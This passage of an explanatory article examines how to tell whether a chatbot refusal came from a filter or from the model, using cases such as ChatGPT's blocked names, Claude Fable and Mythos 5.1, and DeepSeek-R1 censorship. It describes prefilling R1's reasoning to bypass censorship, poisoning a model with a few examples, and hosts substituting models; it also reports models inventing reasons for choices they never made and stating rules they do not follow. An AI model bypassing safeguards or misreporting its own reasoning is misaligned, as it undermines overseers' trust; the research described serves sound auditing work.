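One attempt in each place isn't enough, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a tester sends a question ten times to the app and ten times to a private copy, and gets four refusals from the app and none from the copy. If both had the same refusal rate, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that all four refusals would come from the app as C(10,4)/C(20,4) = 210/4,845, or about 0.04. With three refusals the probability is 0.11, which chance could easily explain, and with eight it is 0.0004. The test can show that the deployments differ, but the tester still has to work out which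 difference between them is responsible.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The answer stopped where the name should have appeared, and the app displayed an error saying it couldn't produce a response. Users soon found other names that caused the same error, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a harassment accusation against him.

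The technology site Ars Technica reported that the names did not cause this problem in OpenAI's API or in its Playground, a test page for developers. That matches the second row of the table, where the refusal occurs only in the app. A system prompt could also explain a refusal that occurs only in the app, but a model told to avoid a name would normally write around it or decline in a sentence. An answer that cuts off abruptly at one name looks much more like the result of an output filter.

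OpenAI confirmed that explanation for one of the names. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and kept the name out of responses. ChatGPT could write that name again within days, while several of the other names still stopped it. OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the app's safeguards, so the case isn't evidence about refusals in ChatGPT today. But it is a rare example of outsiders comparing two deployments, concluding that a tool outside the model was responsible, and having the company confirm it.

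### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the company's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have identical weights. If Fable 5.1 blocks a request and Mythos 5.1 answers it under the same conditions, the difference must come from something other than the weights.

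The differences concern cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards block exploit development, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) and vulnerability scans of compiled programs. They also block research and development in the life sciences. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 usually answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 usually answers the blocked biology requests. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these restrictions for vetted users.

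Mythos 5.1 has safeguards of its own, so it isn't just Fable 5.1 without filters. One sentence in the system card describes it as having "no safeguards", but the card's summary calls its safeguards more permissive, and Anthropic says that members of its life sciences programme get relaxed rules for professional research while all other safeguards stay in place. If a biologist using Mythos 5.1 gets a refusal on a cybersecurity question, it may therefore have come from a filter. Anthropic did switch the safeguards off for its own cybersecurity tests.

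In one of those tests, a model receives records of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn them into working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic didn't report separate cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers fired consistently across the tests and Opus 4.8, an older model, took over. Someone who ran the tests on Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

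On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable ran with its production safeguards, and when they intervened on a task, a less capable model completed it. Anthropic says this likely lowered Fable's score. The gap can't come from a difference in the weights, though random variation may account for part of it.

Fable 5.1's classifiers must sometimes block requests that the model would have refused anyway, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. An outside firm, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and described its "refusal behavior" on cybersecurity tasks as consistently restrictive. That finding covers the model and the classifiers together, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals came from the model itself.

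Few outsiders can run the comparison. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic had not yet added it to its programme for cybersecurity professionals.

### What a system prompt changes

The system card also compares the model in two setups without filters. For its tests of harmful and harmless requests, Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it uses in production. It ran the model through the API without a system prompt, and on claude.ai, its chat site, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. The harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

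| Model | Harmless requests refused, API without system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models refused more often on claude.ai than through the API. Fable 5.1 refused about 34 of every 10,000 harmless requests on claude.ai and none through the API. The model itself wrote all of those refusals, but a tester who tried one of the refused requests both ways would see a refusal only on claude.ai and might wrongly blame a filter.

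The system prompt had a larger effect on harmful requests. Anthropic's graders counted Fable 5.1's responses to these requests as harmful 5.3% of the time through the API and 0.5% of the time on claude.ai. Some of the harmless responses weren't refusals, since a model can also redirect the user safely. In longer conversations that tested child safety, the model responded appropriately in 84% through the API and 100% on claude.ai.

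The same results show roughly how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, also share an underlying model. Through the API, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference well within the margins of error. The system prompt changed Fable 5's score by 17 times that difference.

Fallback can reverse the usual pattern because, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it is on by default only in the apps. If a classifier blocks a cybersecurity question to Fable 5.1, the app user may get a full answer from Opus 4.8, while a developer who hasn't set up fallback gets an empty response. A tester who counts refusals could conclude that the API has the stricter filter, even though the same classifier blocked the question both times.

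### DeepSeek-R1 outside DeepSeek's servers

Open weights allow a cleaner test, because DeepSeek can't put a filter on someone else's machine. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied how the published version of DeepSeek's R1 responds to politically sensitive questions.

They wanted questions that R1 avoids and other models answer. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was little use, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them, and many asked for something harmful. So the researchers built their own set:

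1. They collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and used them, along with other material from the same archive, to define 96 sensitive topics.
2. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more.
3. They removed every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the rest to R1 and kept only those that it refused or answered with propaganda.

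About 10,030 English questions remained. The set included only questions R1 had failed to answer, so its size doesn't measure how often R1 refuses. The researchers estimated that separately with 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 topics. R1 avoided all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. Its lowest avoidance rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

In the main set, R1 explicitly declined to answer only 2.7% of the questions, or about 270. It gave a stock patriotic answer to the other 97.3%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. Counting only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

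R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the reasoning section was empty in both kinds of censored reply. Naseh and colleagues therefore began the reasoning section with a phrase R1 often uses, and repeated the phrase if the first attempt failed. R1 then reasoned about the question and gave a full answer in 97.86% of cases.

This result is good evidence that the behaviour came from the weights. The added phrase didn't change the subject of the question, so an input filter triggered by the subject should still have blocked it. The stock patriotic answers also suggest that the weights were responsible, as evasive answers generally do.

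R1's avoidance rate also varied by language. When the researchers translated the questions, it avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. An English question in the app and a Farsi translation on a private machine would therefore be a poor comparison. The English rate was 100% only because of how the researchers chose the questions, so the lower rates in other languages may partly reflect chance.

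Naseh and colleagues found much less censorship in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. When they ran it locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, most of them about Tiananmen Square. The same model was significantly stricter on Alibaba's chat site. They give no refusal rate for the site and call the cause opaque. It could be a filter, a system prompt or both. But because the model refused so few questions locally, its training alone is unlikely to explain why the site often declines them.

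### Two questions in three places

A smaller test compared three of the four kinds of deployment, leaving out the developers' APIs. Soon after DeepSeek released its V3 model, the blogger who writes Interconnected asked DeepSeek and Qwen models whether anything politically significant happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. He ran the models on his laptop, on the companies' official chat sites and at Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France.

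| Deployment | DeepSeek, 1989 | DeepSeek, Xi | Qwen, 1989 | Qwen, Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Official chat site | Declined | Declined | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, in the style of state media | Answered | Answered |

Qwen answered the question about Xi everywhere except on Alibaba's site, where an error message appeared. The best explanation is a filter on Alibaba's servers. Ablove and colleagues later recorded filter errors from the same service.

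DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret. If refusals came only from DeepSeek's servers, the model at Nebius should have answered both questions normally. Instead, it refused one and answered the other in the style of a news agency, much as R1 did for Naseh and colleagues. The laptop's answers were much freer, but that could be because it ran DeepSeek-V2, an older model, while the other two deployments may have run V3.

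Interconnected concluded that the censorship happens "in the cloud layer". The Qwen results fit this, but the DeepSeek test can't separate the effect of the cloud from the effect of a newer model. The author made only modest claims for his testing, which he says took less than an hour.

Naseh and colleagues later ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure and got a similar mixture. The model gave stock answers to 12.9% of the R1 questions and explicitly refused 0.5%, mostly those about the Tiananmen massacre. A refusal of the 1989 question at Nebius could therefore easily have come from V3 itself.

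### Newer evidence on Chinese models

The best-known academic comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026), is less helpful for this purpose than its subject suggests. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were just technically weaker.

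But Pan and Xu compared different models rather than the same model in different settings. Their Chinese group included Baidu's Ernie Bot, which users reached through Baidu's servers, so its refusals could have come from training or from a filter. The questions date from June 2023, and the non-Chinese group included models as old as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

In more recent evaluations, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

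These figures measure what the models claim, not how often they refuse. A model that refused every question would repeat no talking points and get a perfect score. The figures do show the effects of political training, which a filter couldn't have produced. They can't be compared with the share of questions that Kimi's website blocked in March 2025, because the model, the questions and the measure are all different.

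CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models. In the summary released in July, NIST (2026) adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. So when a self-hosted copy answers a sensitive question, somebody may have altered the model.

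### What else differs between deployments

Comparisons between deployments go wrong most often because the tester has changed more than the filter. For example, the private copy may be a different model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so someone who runs "DeepSeek-R1" at home is almost certainly using one of six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it, meaning that they were trained on R1's output. These models mostly lack R1's political censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that they censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions that R1 had avoided. A tester who mistook one of them for R1 would conclude that R1 answers freely and that only DeepSeek's app blocks answers.

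Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models still followed Chinese political positions after Japanese companies had retrained them. By contrast, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts to remove its censorship. The resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions. The parent model's name is therefore a poor guide to what a derived model will refuse.

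A few training examples are enough to make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored replies about Taiwan to about 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. When they added only ten examples, all the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5% of its answers.

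Hosts also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run. This alters the weights only slightly, but it can change whether the model answers or refuses a borderline request. For a fair comparison, the tester should use the original precision, or at least know what precision the host uses.

Chat formatting can matter more than compression. The software that runs a model uses a template to turn a conversation into one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins. A few words at the start of R1's reasoning reversed nearly all its censored replies, so a host whose template opens the reasoning section differently could get different refusal rates from the same weights.

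When an app searches the web first, it gives the model pages to summarise as well as a question to answer. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate deleted Chinese articles and Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics, and saw no censorship. After a search, the model may therefore write about events that a private copy would avoid if asked directly. This may be why DeepSeek's website deleted answers more often after a search.

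Third-party hosts may run their own filters, and even the developer's filters can differ between hosts. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it released the new version first on its own apps and API, and listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms as still to follow. Until those platforms got the update, a harmless biology question could have passed on claude.ai and been blocked on Amazon's, although the model was the same and Anthropic had designed both filters.

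A tester can control several of these differences through an API by keeping the wording and settings the same everywhere and leaving search off. The tester can then send the request with and without the app's system prompt, which some companies publish. If the API refuses only with the prompt, the app's refusal may well have come from the model. If it answers both times, a filter becomes more likely.

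### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

The method depends on the model being the same in both places, and a host's label doesn't guarantee that. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the published weights, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

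They measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form this is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are separate replies from the host, y and y′ are separate replies from the trusted copy, E is an average, and k measures how similar two texts are. One simple choice for k counts the positions at which the two texts have the same character. If the host serves the same model, a host reply resembles a reference reply as much as it resembles another host reply, and the three terms cancel.

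For example, suppose each reply is one word and k is 1 if two words match and 0 if they don't. The host writes "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20%, while the reference copy writes each 50% of the time. Two host replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two reference replies match with probability 0.5, and so do one reply from each. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Two random samples of replies can differ even when they come from the same model, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. In a permutation test, the tester pools all the replies, shuffles the labels "host" and "reference" many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two endpoints probably differ.

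With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test caught the typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. A tester who chose one of these endpoints at random would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of using a model that differed from Meta's. A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, retraining, a watermark or different software settings.

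Harmless prompts should not trigger filters, so a tester can use them to compare the models behind the endpoints, then repeat the test with sensitive prompts. If the endpoints match on recipes and travel advice but differ on Chinese politics, a filter at one of them is a plausible cause, and so is narrow retraining. The Taiwan experiment suggests that retraining on a few dozen examples can transform a model's behaviour on one subject while leaving much of the rest unchanged, so a test on harmless prompts might miss it.

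*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle changes, or a host that substitutes another model for some requests at random. Partial substitution is hard to detect because MMD² falls with the square of the share of requests sent to the other model. If that share is 10%, MMD² is a hundredth of its value for a full substitution. Log probabilities, where a host provides them, give a stronger test because they show directly how likely the model is to produce each token.

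Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the host, which also makes the audit harder for the host to recognise. The tester generates, say, nine replies to the same prompt from the trusted copy, scores all ten and records the rank of the host's reply. If the models are the same, each of the ten ranks is equally likely. If the host's replies consistently rank near the top or the bottom over many prompts, the host is probably serving a different model.

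None of these tests works well for comparing an app with an API. The app's system prompt alone changes the distribution of replies, so the test would report a difference even if the weights were identical. Closed models also have no public reference copy. Outsiders know that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights because Anthropic has said they do.

### From a private refusal back to the app

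An answer from a faithful private copy is usually more informative than a refusal from it. If the copy answers a question ten times out of ten under the same conditions as the app, its true refusal rate is probably below 26%. If the app refuses the question every time, it must be adding something that causes the refusals.

A refusal from the private copy proves that the model can refuse, but not that it produced the refusal in the app, because an input filter would have acted before the model had a chance to reply. Suppose the app's filter blocks a share f of attempts at a question, and the model refuses a share p of those that get through. The filter's share of all refusals is

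f / (f + (1 − f)p)

If the filter blocks 90% of attempts and the model would refuse every time, the filter still causes 90% of the refusals. If the model would refuse only one time in five, the filter causes 98% of them. The private test measures the model's refusal rate (p), which hardly affects the filter's share of refusals in this example. That share depends mainly on how often the filter blocks attempts (f), and only evidence from the app itself can show that.

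DeepSeek provides a real example. When Naseh and colleagues asked the published R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it couldn't answer and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. Meyer also saw a refusal on this subject in DeepSeek's app, but the deleted answer showed that it came from a filter.

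## Whether the refusal fits the conversation

Anyone can compare a refusal with the conversation around it, though most users can't run a private copy of the model. A model receives the whole exchange before it writes, so it can name the part of the request that caused the problem, help with the rest, and give the same reason again if the user objects. A canned message from a filter does none of this, and the model may answer the next question as though no refusal had occurred.

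Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals across their 16 models supplied something useful in place of what the user had asked for, and 55% offered help with something else. A substitute that suits the request is very strong evidence that a language model wrote the refusal. The lack of one favours a filter by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (1/0.61). This evidence is even weaker after requests about violent or sexual crimes, where the models supplied the fewest substitutes. An offer to help with something else is weak evidence either way, because DeepSeek's canned message also makes one.

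*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts errors and missing output as system refusals, and generated text that declines the request as model refusals. A filter's canned message in the chat could easily be counted as a model refusal, because it looks like generated text until someone checks whether it fits the conversation.

### One conversation with two endings

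Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a ladder they need to clean their gutters, and gets a helpful answer. The user then says their ladder is in a neighbour's locked shed and asks how to remove the padlock.

A model that refuses might reply, "I won't help with the padlock, because the shed is his even though the ladder is yours. I can write him a message asking for it back." The user objects that the shed's owner is away until Friday, and the model suggests asking whether anyone else has a key. When the user accepts the offer of a message, the model writes one that mentions the ladder and the gutters.

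If a filter blocks the request, the app shows "Sorry, I can't help with that." The user again objects that he is away until Friday. What happens next depends on what the app keeps in the conversation it sends to the model:

- If the app deletes the blocked exchange, the model has never received anything about a neighbour. It may ask, "Who is away until Friday?"
- If the app keeps the question without a reply, the model may start answering it, perhaps with advice about the padlock.
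- If the app keeps the question and stores the canned message as one of the model's replies, the model may defend a refusal it didn't write.

The first two outcomes are good evidence of a filter block. In the third, the later conversation fits the refusal perfectly, even though a filter caused the refusal.

A cheerful answer to a harmless next question is weak evidence of a filter, because a model that has just refused can also move on. The evidence is stronger if the model has lost track of the refused request. This check also helps identify refusals from a model that follows an operator's fixed wording. Such a refusal may be as curt as a filter's, but the model can still refer to the request afterwards.

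In Anthropic's API, the developer's software decides what the model receives on the turn after a block. If a classifier stops a streamed answer midway and another model takes over, the second model receives the text so far and continues from there. A sudden change of style or caution in the middle of an answer can therefore be a sign of a filter.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Some services show the model's reasoning, so outsiders can also check whether a refusal fits that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with a plan to decline and the refusal gives the same grounds, the model almost certainly wrote the refusal. If the model plans an answer in its reasoning but a refusal follows, a filter may have intervened, but the model may also have learned to write answers that differ from its reasoning.

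In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such mismatches in DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage of 2021. They sent all the requests through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

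For each topic they calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of 0 means the model reasoned about the topic but used none of the topic's words in the answer.

| Result | Topics | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Error reading "Content Exists Risk" | 4 | Filter block |
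| Empty reply | 8 | Filter block or a server fault |
| On-topic reasoning, relevance score of 0 | 72 | Training or a filter |
| At least one topic word in the answer | 562 | Mostly ordinary or softened answers |

About 2% of the topics got no reply, and another 11% got an answer that avoided every topic word. These answers were more common for specific events than for general issues. None of the 20 comparison topics had either problem, but even at the same 11% rate, a group of 20 would have no answers that avoided every topic word about 9% of the time.

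Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have said without interference. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, treated V3's reply as the expected answer, and compared its wording with that of R1's own answer. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's version. On general issues, R1's answers used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's did. These words are common in the Communist Party's newspaper.

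This comparison has a serious weakness. R1 writes both its reasoning and its answer, so V3's reply shows what a different model would have done with R1's reasoning. V3 also has its own political training. Some of the differences may come from using two different models or from random sampling.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gaps point to covert filtering, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek hasn't said whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer. Their design can't distinguish training from filtering as the cause in the 72 cases. The relevance score is 0 whether the answer is a canned sentence, an evasive essay or a good answer that uses synonyms. Checking the 72 answers for repeated wording would help identify the canned ones.

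R1's weights are public, so a better test would be to run the same 646 prompts on a private copy. Mismatches that also appeared there would have to come from training. The earlier local study of R1 used different questions, but the censored replies it collected had empty reasoning sections, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

### Asking the model why it refused

Many users ask the chatbot why it refused, but its answer is the weakest evidence in the conversation. A filter's decision normally leaves no trace in the text that the model receives, so the model has to answer from the conversation and its training. If the canned message is in the history as an earlier reply, it looks like something the model wrote. The chatbot in the ladder example might then explain that it declined because the shed belongs to the neighbour. The model might well have refused for that reason, but it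 played no part in the block.

To learn whether models would notice that such a message isn't theirs, researchers have tested them with other kinds of inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, as reasoning, as the opening of an answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

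Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had written. The type most like a canned message is a complete earlier reply, and the other results imply that Opus 4.5 recognised 9% of these. At that rate, it would accept the other 91% as its own, so "Yes, I wrote that" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.91, which is almost no evidence against a filter.

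A denial looks much more useful in this experiment, but denials aren't reliable everywhere. When Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 records of coding tasks, it disowned most of its own successful work as well as other models' work. Some models claimed successful work more often than failures. In one batch of transcripts, hidden formatting tags had revealed which text was inserted, and removing them changed the results substantially.

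A canned refusal may be easier to spot than these insertions if its style doesn't match the model's, since Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style made detection more likely. But it may be harder to spot when the request is risky, because the model would often have refused anyway, and three of the four models that detected insertions better than chance did so significantly more often when the text contradicted their preferences.

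Models also don't usually volunteer that something is wrong. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in 2,772 conversation items and gave them to 14 models. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 did fairly well, scoring 0.80 on a measure of how well it ranked replaced replies above original ones, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers only told the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

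There is some evidence that models react to their own text without being able to report it reliably. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. It was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued other text. This difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

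The models could also report inserted text when asked, but G. and Lindsey found that this ability relied on a different internal mechanism, which became active only in response to the question. A model might therefore process a canned message as unfamiliar text and still claim to have written it.

### Invented reasons

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a false claim of authorship can come with a false reason. Researchers asked Claude models what word came to mind after reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word. When they then asked whether the model had meant to say it, models typically replied that it was an accident.

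Next, the researchers added a pattern associated with the forced word to Opus 4.1's activations at the earlier sentence. They repeated this for 50 pairs of sentences and words. At the right strength and depth in the network, the model apologised significantly less often and could claim that it had intended the word, making up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect.

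The models' first, correct denials show that they can sometimes identify words they didn't choose. But a random word is much more conspicuous than a polite refusal after a dubious request. Nothing in the second part of the experiment happens in a normal chat, either, but it shows that a model can give a fluent account of a choice it never made.

Even when the model did refuse, its account of its own rules may be wrong. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies in 45 categories of harm, such as whether they ever made exceptions. Mittal then compared these policies with 47,496 replies to test requests. The score was the share of predictable cases in which the model did what its stated policy implied:

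| Model | Consistency with its own stated rules |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 |

Models usually failed by stating that they refuse every request in a category and then complying with some. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, stated an absolute ban on religious proselytising and then helped with it. o4-mini did best, partly because the score left out the 13 categories for which the model gave no testable policy.

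Filters may also have affected these scores. Mittal ran all four models through Microsoft's Azure and counted any reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal. An empty or very short reply caused by a filter could therefore have counted as behavior that matched the model's earlier statement.

### Testing a reason on new requests

A stated reason becomes much better evidence if it predicts what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement:

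1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question that differs in one or two details.
3. Another model predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers put the new question to the first model and check both predictions.

They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

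gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If 70% of predictions are correct without the explanation and 78% are correct with it, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model that explains a filter block is likewise explaining another system's decision, so its reasons should presumably predict less.

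Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues used questions about heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, with two possible answers each. They didn't test refusals, but a user can apply the same method to one. In the ladder example, the model's reason was that the shed belongs to someone else. That gives different predictions from a simple filter that blocks instructions for removing padlocks:

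| New request | If the reason is true | If the filter is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a padlock from the user's own shed | Answer | Block |
| Remove the neighbour's padlock after he asks for help | Answer | Block |
| Climb through the neighbour's shed window for the ladder | Refusal | No block, so the model decides |

The test is more reliable if the user writes down the predictions first and sends each request several times in new conversations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both answers and explanations can change between identical runs, so one successful prediction isn't enough. It also helps to have someone else make predictions without seeing the model's reason, because many refusals are easy to guess without it.

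If the first two requests get answers and the third gets a refusal that mentions ownership, the results rule out the padlock filter and suggest that the stated reason is the real one. They don't prove that the model wrote the original refusal, because a more sophisticated filter that reads the whole conversation could have applied the same ownership rule before the model responded.

Another version of the test is to ask the model for the smallest change to the request that would get an answer, and then try it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with film reviews and pairs of sentences. Ten models each classified a text, edited it to change their own verdict, and classified the edited version. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

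When the researchers first asked a model to identify the main reasons for its verdict, its edits matched human judgements of the important passages more closely but changed the verdict less often. Asking for a careful rationale can therefore produce an explanation that looks better but is less reliable for predicting what would change the verdict. For refusals, the results from Kalyvas and colleagues suggest trying the change the model proposes rather than judging how convincing it sounds.

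A model can also predict whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) described 300 requests, with two rewordings of each, to four models and asked whether they would refuse. Gondil then sent the models the same requests in new conversations. Overall accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

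Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its own behaviour give rough evidence about whether a filter is responsible for a refusal. The model predicted correctly for about 98.8% of the requests it consistently answered and 96.5% of those it consistently refused. Suppose it predicts that it will answer a request, but the service refuses every time. The probability of that prediction is about 0.99 if a filter is blocking a request the model would readily answer, and about 0.035 if the model itself always refuses. The prediction is therefore about 28 times as likely if a filter is responsible. For borderline requests, this likelihood ratio drops to about 4 (0.778/0.212).

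There are two practical problems. Gondil sorted replies by how fully they refused, with no separate category for filter blocks, so some of the behaviour that the models had to predict may have come from a filter. And the question "Would you refuse this?" has to include the request, so an input filter may block the question too.

### Hidden reasoning

The model's reasoning would often be better evidence than any explanation given afterwards, but outsiders may not get to see it. Developers who use Claude can ask for summarised thinking. A summary may show that the model considered refusing, but it can also leave out the decisive sentence, so a summary that doesn't mention refusing is only weak evidence of a filter.

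Asking the model to write out its full reasoning can itself trigger a filter block, under Anthropic's reasoning_extraction category. The block usually results from requests for verbatim reasoning, the model's private notes, or a "reasoning" field that the model must fill in before answering. Such a request can be in a system prompt or tool description, so a user may trigger the block without having asked for any reasoning.

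This can easily mislead someone investigating an earlier refusal. If they ask the chatbot to show exactly how it decided, a classifier may block the question, whatever caused the first refusal, and they may conclude that the model is hiding its motives. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of the actions Claude took. A tester who wants a reason they can test with new requests should ask for the short explanation.

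## Combining the evidence

A refusal often comes with several weak signs and no decisive one. It may be short, quick and vague, for example, and the user may have no access to labels or to another copy of the model. Likelihood ratios make it possible to combine such signs, using a form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable a filter block is than a model refusal before anyone considers the sign. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. Odds of x to 1 mean that the probability of a filter block is x/(x + 1).

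Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a filter blocked the request start at 1 to 1. The refusal has fixed wording, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and it arrived fast, which has a ratio of 4. If the two signs are independent, the posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, and the probability of a filter block is 12/13, or about 92%.

Independence has to hold within each group. Among model refusals, the fast ones must be no more likely than the slow ones to have fixed wording, and the same must be true among filter blocks. This often fails, because a model may have a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", which is both fixed and quick to write. Invented counts show how much this matters:

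| Sign | Of 100 filter blocks | Of 100 model refusals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| Fast reply | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Both, if independent | 72 | 6 | 12 |
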